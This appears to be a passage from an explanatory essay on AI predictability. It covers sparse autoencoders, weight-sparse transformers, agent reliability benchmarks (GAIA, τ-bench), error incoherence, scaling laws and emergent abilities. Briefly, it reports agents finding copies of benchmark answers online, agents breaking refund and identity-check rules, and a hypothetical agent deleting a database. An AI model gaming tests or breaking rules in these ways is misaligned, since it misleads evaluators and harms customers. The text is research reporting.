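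The results for photographs are more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and narrowed the layer before the final scores. For each successful attack, they compared the predicted and actual effects on the eight classes other than the original and the target, using the overlaps to make the predictions. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with 2 units for the ten classes, but only 0.16 with 10 units. The predictions were therefore best in a network too inaccurate for most practical uses, which classified just 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the ten-unit network.

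But overlap can increase without such a narrow layer. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small during training, also reduces the number of directions in which a layer's activity varies much. As the researchers increased weight decay, this number dropped from 29 to 6 in a layer with 384 units, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This complicates the evidence from ResNet18. Activity that varies in fewer directions should be easier for a sparse autoencoder to describe, but it leaves features less room, so an accurate description doesn't guarantee less overlap.

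Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The weak correlation in the ten-unit network is consistent with this conclusion, although it reflects only the overlaps between classes in the last layer. Features in earlier layers may interfere too, but the researchers would have to identify those features before they could measure the interference.

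### Separating the features after training

Researchers usually look for those features with sparse autoencoders. Let h be the activity of one layer, as a list of numbers. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs h as Dz. The standard version minimizes

‖h − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps most entries at zero. The columns of D are the directions the autoencoder has found. To work out what a direction represents, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most and, ideally, change its strength to see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

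Barez and colleagues report that such methods have recovered millions of distinct features from shared layers. Many have a much clearer meaning than single neurons, and researchers have shown that some of them influence what the model does. This is good evidence that much of what looks confused in single neurons becomes clearer along other directions. It doesn't prove that superposition occurs, because autoencoders can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition.

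The method also underestimates how strong features are. If a feature has a true strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the formula is lowest when the feature's entry is 0.9, because a smaller entry reduces the penalty. Newer versions avoid this shrinkage, for instance by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries without penalizing their size.

A harder problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a network has one direction for "animal" and another for "dog", and both are active whenever it processes a dog. The autoencoder can use one fewer entry by adding the "animal" direction to its "dog" feature. Its "animal" feature will then respond to cats and horses but not to dogs, so anyone using it to monitor the network would miss every dog. Barez and colleagues also list features that never activate, duplicates, and features that differ between training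 runs. If two runs on the same network produce different features, at least some of them presumably reflect the method as well as the network.

An autoencoder's formula lets it find only one kind of feature, a direction whose strength can vary. Barez and colleagues cite many representations that don't fit this description. They add that researchers mostly look for concepts people already understand, so concepts that are important to a network's computation but match no human category remain largely unexplored.

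Even when researchers know a network's features, they still have to work out how the network combines them. They describe this with a circuit, the set of parts and connections that carry out a particular task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) notes that one method based on autoencoder features needed thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. A newer method gives clearer circuits for production models, but it doesn't fully explain why a model uses particular earlier words.

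So far, these tools may also add little to predictability. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. Agents with tools that read the model's internal activity did no better than agents that had only transcripts of its behaviour.

### Training a network to have readable circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangle from forming. They trained transformers, the usual design for language models, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. It gradually reduced the number of weights it kept, until only about 1 in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread one concept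 over many neurons.

The team wrote 20 small tasks to compare these models with ordinary ones, which researchers call dense. In each task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to continue correctly after a variable, depending on whether the program defined it earlier as text or as a set.

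For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. They removed parts of the model, by fixing each one at its average activity, until removing more would raise the loss above a target. The target was usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They then counted the remaining connections. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one that was equally good at predicting code overall. Removing only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance, so the model depended on those parts.

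The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. The sign of that value determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

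In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether readability extends beyond circuits that researchers choose. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

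By this test, 15.0% of the non-zero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable short description. In the fairest comparison, between two models of the same design trained on the same simple stories, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. These descriptions explain when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most of the sparse models' non-zero weights had no such description, though some of those weights may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby words can't express.

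### A failure that the circuit predicted

Another of the 20 tasks is to close a list in Python. A simple list ends with one square bracket, and a list inside another ends with two. In one sparse model, Gao and colleagues found a circuit with three steps. The model marks every opening bracket, an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

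Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose each opening bracket scores 1 and every other token scores 0. In 20 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold of 0.07 separates the two cases. But in 80 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.025, so the model will probably mistake the inner list for a simple one. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a simple list will probably cause the opposite mistake.

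Both predictions were correct. The full model, not just the circuit, failed on long lists, and its errors varied with the size of the average, as the circuit implied. The researchers also fooled the model with a misleading comment. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too, although nobody had worked out how they count brackets.

This failure was foreseeable because the researchers knew which inputs would cause errors before trying them. Testing could have found the weakness, but only if someone had thought to try very long lists. The failure in dense models suggests that they use a similar average, though a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

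Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. Even in the bracket circuit, the main parts had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the description leaves out had another 1,217. The circuits also fail a stricter test, in which researchers replace the values of the supposedly irrelevant parts with their values on other inputs instead of their average values. Drori, who trained the pair of models on simple stories, warned in 2026 that such circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful, meaning they don't accurately describe what the full model does.

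### The cost of readable networks

For a model of fixed size, sparsity trades performance for interpretability. As Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero, the circuits became smaller but the model got worse at predicting code. When they made the model larger and kept the number of non-zero weights the same, performance and interpretability both improved. A larger model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron needs fewer of them. This result supports the view that better methods can reduce the trade-off. But the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. Longer training made the models better at predicting code but generally made their circuits larger.

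The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Readable models of tabular data can also take longer to train, but the tables are small enough that this often doesn't matter. With language models, the developer's budget limits performance, so a sparse model built on the same budget would be much weaker.

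Some of the waste comes from current training methods, which leave many neurons unused, and Gao and colleagues expect to reduce it. Some comes from the hardware. The fastest parts of an AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they gain little when most of the numbers in a block are zero. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these parts can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Even a chip built for sparse models would need extra space to route each weight separately, so the researchers think such models can never be as efficient as dense ones. They doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable systems, and they acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

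Researchers have proposed using sparse models to study dense ones. One option is to build a series of readable models, up to the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for the same circuits in larger systems. Another is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, with connections that translate each model's activity into the other's. In an early trial on small models, the researchers changed the part of a sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change into its dense partner, which became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect.

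## Do more capable language models behave more predictably?

Nobody can yet interpret the most capable language models as Gao and colleagues interpreted their small sparse ones, so people mostly learn how such a model will behave by testing it. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but so far they have become more predictable only in some respects. Newer models state confidence levels closer to their real success rate, and they break fewer rules. But they still often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and their confidence remains a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

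The main evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The agents did two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, in which the agent must change bookings and issue refunds according to the airline's policy. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

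### Measuring four dimensions of reliability

The study divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries. To measure consistency, the researchers ran every task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest (0.25) when half of the runs succeed. The score for outcome consistency compares the two:

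1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on a task it solves in 4 of 5 runs, and 0.04 on a task it solves in 3 of 5. The final score is the average over all tasks.

An earlier preprint gave both of these agents a score of 0. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research team's website, explains that the old formula used a variance estimate meant for inferring properties of a large population from a small sample. For 4 successes in 5 runs, that estimate is 0.2. The formula divided it by 0.16, the variance at that success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. This gave −0.25, which the program replaced with 0. Every task with mixed results scored 0 for the same reason, so the preprint made agents look less consistent than they were.

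Other consistency scores compare, from run to run, the actions an agent takes, their order, and how much time and money it spends.

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness is 0.9. The researchers tried casual rewordings with typos and abbreviations, changed data formats, and simulated faults such as a website that fails to respond.

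For predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether this confidence matches the success rate. The program puts tasks with similar confidence into groups and computes

1 − Σ (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on half of its tasks and solves 60% of them. On the other half, it states 50% confidence and solves 50%. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15, so the calibration score is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

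Discrimination is the chance that an agent stated higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. This is the AUC from the pneumonia study, and guessing again gives 0.5. Calibration and discrimination can differ greatly. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same on the tasks it solved and the tasks it failed. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, and is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

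For safety, another language model read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as refunding too much or failing to check a customer's identity. The score is

1 − (chance of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, gets a safety score of 0.98. The overall reliability score is the mean of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, and does not include safety. The researchers use the Brier score for predictability.

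### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both sets of tasks, but overall reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The Princeton team also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The table compares the least and most accurate agents on the team's leaderboard and gives the range across all 15.

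| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 16.7–80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.78 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
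| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67–0.99 |

The agent with an accuracy of 16.7% has an overall reliability of 0.69, which shows how much consistent failure can raise the score. Reliability seems to lag behind accuracy, perhaps partly because weak agents start so high on the reliability scale. The separate measures are more informative than the overall score.

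Agents improved most clearly at following rules. The most capable model from each company had the best record, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Most agents also handled technical faults well. They handled rewording less well, even though an unresponsive website seems a more serious problem than an abbreviation. Most of the newest models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when the wording changed, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a booking system allows only a few sensible actions, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to a completely different search.

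Consistency improved little. Even the most accurate agent's score of 0.85 leaves considerable variation. An agent would score about that if it got the same result in all five runs on three-quarters of its tasks, and a different result in one of the five runs on each of the rest. If an airline used such an agent, many customers with the same problem would get different answers.

A single test does not show such variation. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of 12 language models as tools for medical assessment, ran each model three times and found that several had excellent results in one run and failed outright in another. An agent that solves a task in 80% of attempts has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times.

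Rabanser and colleagues also report that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The leaderboard fits this explanation better for actions than for outcomes. The most accurate agent had the second-lowest score for taking its actions in the same order, but the four most accurate agents had the four highest scores for outcome consistency. This is only a rough check, because accuracy isn't the same as size. Having more ways to solve a task makes an agent harder to audit, but it doesn't necessarily make the result less predictable if most of those ways work.

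Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy. On τ-bench they were not significantly more consistent.

These findings cover only two sets of tasks. The researchers tested each model with only one set of tools and instructions per benchmark, and different software around the same models could produce different results. The language model that judged safety can also make mistakes. On GAIA, some agents found copies of the answers online, and others could have read them from a file. The researchers closed these loopholes for the final version.

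### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Some variation between runs is deliberate. A language model computes a score z for every possible next token and usually picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets nearly all of the probability, so at temperature zero the program takes that token. Rabanser and colleagues used this setting wherever they could, and the runs still differed.

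As with the answers about Richard Feynman, one cause is rounding. It makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the load on the server. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a large model carries out billions of additions for each token.

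The effect is usually too small to matter, but if the top two tokens have scores of 12.0001 and 12.0000, a tiny error can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text can change too. When an agent searches, one different word can bring up a different page and lead to a different answer.

The variation in this study probably has causes other than rounding. Users cannot set the temperature of the reasoning models, so the researchers ran them at the companies' default settings, which may introduce randomness. Web pages can also change between runs.

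Repeatable arithmetic would remove the variation caused by rounding. Outcome consistency would rise because the agent would either always succeed or always fail at each task. Accuracy would not necessarily change, and the agent could still fail when a customer worded the same request differently.

Making a model more predictable may also reduce its performance. Rabanser and colleagues note that a model may need a temperature above zero to reach its best accuracy, so their results may overstate how reliable such a model would be in use. They also think training for consistency could interfere with the exploration that helps a model discover new strategies. They did not measure either effect.

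### Can stated confidence show which answers are wrong?

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but it is still far from perfect. On τ-bench, every agent was severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models did somewhat better. On GAIA, where calibration was better overall, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Some of the apparent overconfidence on τ-bench came from faulty tasks. An agent that solves a task and says so looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty tasks, calibration improved for almost every agent.

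Discrimination matters more to someone deciding which answers to check. On GAIA, most models' confidence was modestly useful for picking out accurate answers, but newer models were no better at this than older ones, and some of the newest were worse. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but from a very low level. For most models there, keeping only the answers with the highest confidence gave no better accuracy than keeping answers at random.

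A model can be right more often without its errors becoming easier to find. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, for example, had a discrimination score of 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Its Brier score was 0.81, but it would have scored higher by stating 80% confidence on every task (1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84), so a user would have learned more from its overall success rate than from its confidence in each answer.

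Companies might predict failures better by training a separate program to do so or by examining a model's internal activity. Rabanser and colleagues tested self-reported confidence because people who use these models over the internet usually can't do either. Their result therefore shows a limit to how much such users can gain from having an agent abstain when its stated confidence is low, but it doesn't show that failures can't be predicted.

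### Errors on easy questions

Without useful confidence scores, people have to rely on their own sense of what is difficult. They can often work around a system's mistakes if it fails on hard questions and gets easy ones right. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested whether language models fail this way. They compared 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families, dating from 2020 to 2023. Some had been trained only to continue text, while others had also been trained to follow instructions.

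The questions involved addition, anagrams, the locations of cities, science, and practical tasks such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers estimated what percentage of people would fail each question. They asked each one in 15 wordings and classified each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, admissions of ignorance, and other text that did not answer the question.

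Larger models and those with instruction training gave more correct answers. All the models did worse on harder questions, so people's expectations were a useful guide. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which people could safely assume that a model would be right. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. One exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

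The more capable models also avoided fewer questions, often giving wrong answers instead. Suppose an older model gets 30 questions right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The newer model is twice as accurate, but it also gives twice as many wrong answers. If avoidance counts as a failure, wrong answers rise from 29% to 100% of failures. Much of the older models' avoidance was useless text rather than caution, so it isn't good evidence that they could recognize which questions they would get wrong. Still, users can recognize useless text as a failure more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

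Zhou and colleagues confirmed this danger in a second experiment, in which people asked to judge the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. Having people check the models' answers was safe only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

Robustness to wording did improve, though it still varied between questions. The researchers don't claim that greater capability inevitably has these effects. They suggest that training on more difficult text may favour progress on hard questions, and that developers had trained models to avoid hedging. Training with different aims might give different results.

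Newer models seem to have changed this only in part. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave examples of the same failures in four later models from 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but it turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". It and a related model also sometimes spent two minutes or more on a question and then got it wrong instead of declining to answer. The researchers picked these examples to show that the failures persist, so we can't use them to estimate how common the failures are. In 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed the car wash question, which most people would find trivial, in Jo's runs without special instructions.

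Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that calibration and robustness to wording have continued to improve since 2024. The results cannot show whether the newest models are now safe on easy questions, because GAIA's difficulty levels depend on how many steps and tools a task needs, not on how hard people expect it to be.

### Do errors become more random as reasoning gets longer?

A model that makes the same mistake every time is easier to anticipate than one whose mistakes vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how this changes when models reason for longer. They divided a model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

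error = bias² + variance

They defined error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if every error is systematic and 1 if every error is random.

For coding tasks, the researchers applied this to the tests that a program has to pass. Suppose one model's code passes a certain test in 80% of runs. The error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is bias² and 0.16 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.8. If another model's code passes in only 20% of runs, the error is 0.8, bias² is 0.64 and the variance is still 0.16, so the error-incoherence is 0.2. Both models vary equally and would have the same outcome consistency, 0.36. For a single test of this kind, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A higher value therefore means that randomness accounts for more of a model's remaining errors, not that the model behaves more erratically overall.

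The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on probabilities, and they varied the worked examples in the prompt as well as the random choices. On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

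Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared shorter and longer answers to the same question. The longer ones had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole effect. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes random errors, because a model might write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence, which suggests that unusual length is partly a result of such problems.

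Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more systematic than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as random or more so. The trend for the hardest questions was noisy, and the largest of these models had 32 billion weights, so the trend may not hold for much larger systems.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that their paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the everyday one. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments are also consistent with other conclusions. The critics have a point, since passing a test in some runs and failing it in others tells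 us little about whether a model has goals. But the narrower result still matters for predictability, because if errors on long tasks are mostly random, seeing one failure doesn't tell a user much about when the next will come.

One advantage of random errors is that combining several answers tends to cancel them out. Hägele and colleagues found that this reduced error-incoherence. It works less well for an agent whose actions are hard to reverse. For example, if an agent deletes a database in one attempt, averaging that attempt with others won't restore the data.

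### Would enough capability make reliability irrelevant?

A model that was always right would also be consistent, and it could state 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that gains in capability would solve the problem without any special effort if they produced such a model. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that people keep giving them harder ones.

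The argument partly applies even to imperfect models. If an agent's accuracy a is at least 50%, its average outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%, so models must become more consistent as they approach full accuracy.

At 80% accuracy, though, consistency can vary widely. One agent might solve each task in 4 of 5 runs, while another always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. The first has an outcome consistency of 0.36, and the second has a perfect score. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that people can identify a fixed set of failures and take precautions, which they can't do if the failures change with every run.

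How much accuracy would be enough depends on the use. In the essay *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone where mistakes are costly would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before its unpredictability stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach this. (Standards in aviation and industry set still stricter limits for the most dangerous failures.)

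Such a target is particularly difficult to meet on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the task. It will complete a 69-step task about half the time. If users need it to succeed 80% of the time, they can give it tasks of only about 22 steps, and if they need 99.9%, they can't rely on it for even one step. To complete 22 steps with 99.9% reliability, it would need to get each step right about 99.995% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so these figures are too pessimistic, but a model that looks very capable at a 50% success rate may still be reliable only on short tasks.

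Progress could also be faster than the researchers expect. They calculated that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this to happen, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the straight-line projection comes from the preprint, whose consistency scores were faulty.

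Many uses require less reliability. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can benefit from an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and somebody looking for ideas may prefer a model that gives a different answer each time. But if the same model issues refunds and nobody checks them, the 10% it gets wrong will affect customers.

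## Can a network's abilities be forecast before it is trained?

Training a large language model is expensive, so developers want to know beforehand what it will be able to do. They can use much smaller models to forecast one quantity fairly well, the average loss on new text. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30, and 20% gives 1.61.

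### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from the web. When there was plenty of data, the loss followed

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the size of the network multiplies the loss by 0.95. On a graph with logarithmic axes the results lie on a straight line, so a developer can fit the line to small networks and extend it to larger ones. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for 1 billion parameters. For 100 billion, far more than any network in the study had, it gives 1.67. The typical probability of the right token rises from about 9% to 19%.

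This forecast requires no knowledge of what the network has learned, and even the network's shape hardly matters. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

The line has to bend eventually, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla, therefore uses a formula with a floor, like Bartoldson and colleagues' law for adversarial robustness:

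L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss. The second term is the loss from too small a network, and the third is the loss from too little data, with D counted in tokens. To fit the formula, researchers train many models (more than 400 in this case), record N, D and the final loss for each, and search for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the observed ones.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to results for C4, a large collection of web pages, and obtained E = 1.87, A = 521, B = 1,488 and α = β = 0.353. The table shows extrapolations from a small model using these constants, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Computing power is proportional to N × D.

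| Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 13.7 billion | 1 | 1.87 + 0.79 = 2.66 |
| 7 billion | 137 billion | 100 | 1.87 + 0.35 = 2.22 |
| 70 billion | 1.37 trillion | 10,000 | 1.87 + 0.16 = 2.03 |
| 700 billion | 13.7 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.87 + 0.07 = 1.94 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing power divides the part of the loss above the floor by about 2.25. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.44 and the last by 0.09.

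### How far the loss forecasts hold

Kaplan and colleagues found that the trend with computing power held over eight orders of magnitude. They fitted this trend to finished runs, however, and a formula that fits well can still lead to poor decisions. They concluded that a developer with ten times more computing power should make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times more data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they had extrapolated from the early part of training, which biased the result towards large models. GPT-3 and Gopher, two large models of the time, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla results favour about 20.

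A better test is to fit the formula to runs that use little computing power and forecast runs that use much more. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) did this for the Chinchilla formula, with a gap in computing power of up to 50 times. The formula fitted well when all the runs were included, but its forecasts got worse as the gap grew. There is no settled theory of why the loss follows a power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) discusses a popular suggestion that it comes from power laws already in the data, such as the one relating a word's frequency to its rank.

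Even so, this is the clearest case in which performance and predictability go together. A developer who spends more gets a lower loss and can predict roughly how much lower, which makes investing in a large model less risky.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Buyers care about what a model can do, which its loss predicts poorly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) contrasts the smooth fall in loss with abilities that appear abruptly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

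A network's average loss is easier to predict than its individual abilities, just as a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the weather on one day. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem. If the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by only 0.000005, too little to notice on a graph.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. But a later model, PaLM, did better than guessing once Google scaled it from 62 billion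 to 540 billion parameters, without any major change of design.

The size at which an ability appears can also change. In one study, training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon got such training to work in smaller models of a different kind.

### Do harsh scores create the jumps?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is independently right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

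| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If an answer is ten tokens long, every token must be right, and errors are independent, then raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.65 adds about 1 percentage point to the share of right answers. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes just as many wrong tokens but adds 49 points. Steady progress on tokens therefore looks like almost no progress on answers for a long time, followed by a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't independent, but the accuracy of GPT-3 models on arithmetic did fall with answer length roughly as it would if they were.

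Small tests can also make gradual improvement look like a jump. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of getting none right in a test of 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance. They could test only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so any improvement in that range had to look like a jump.

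"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple choice. For one family of models, the multiple-choice answers could be rescored with the Brier score, which isn't all-or-nothing, and the sudden jumps in performance disappeared.

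This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make them easy to forecast. If a developer expects a per-token accuracy between 0.93 and 0.97, the share of ten-token answers that are entirely correct could be from 48% to 74%. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved while accuracy was still near chance, but they couldn't predict from this when accuracy would rise. Users also often need the harsh score, because a telephone number with even one wrong digit is useless.

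Some abilities also appear suddenly even when measured with a different metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions at different points in training. By both accuracy and Brier score, the models did no better than guessing until their loss on ordinary text fell below a threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Someone who knew that number could predict the jump, so a sudden change isn't always unpredictable. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that training runs with different random seeds can fall into two separate groups, in which case one can forecast only the probability that a run will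 land in each group.

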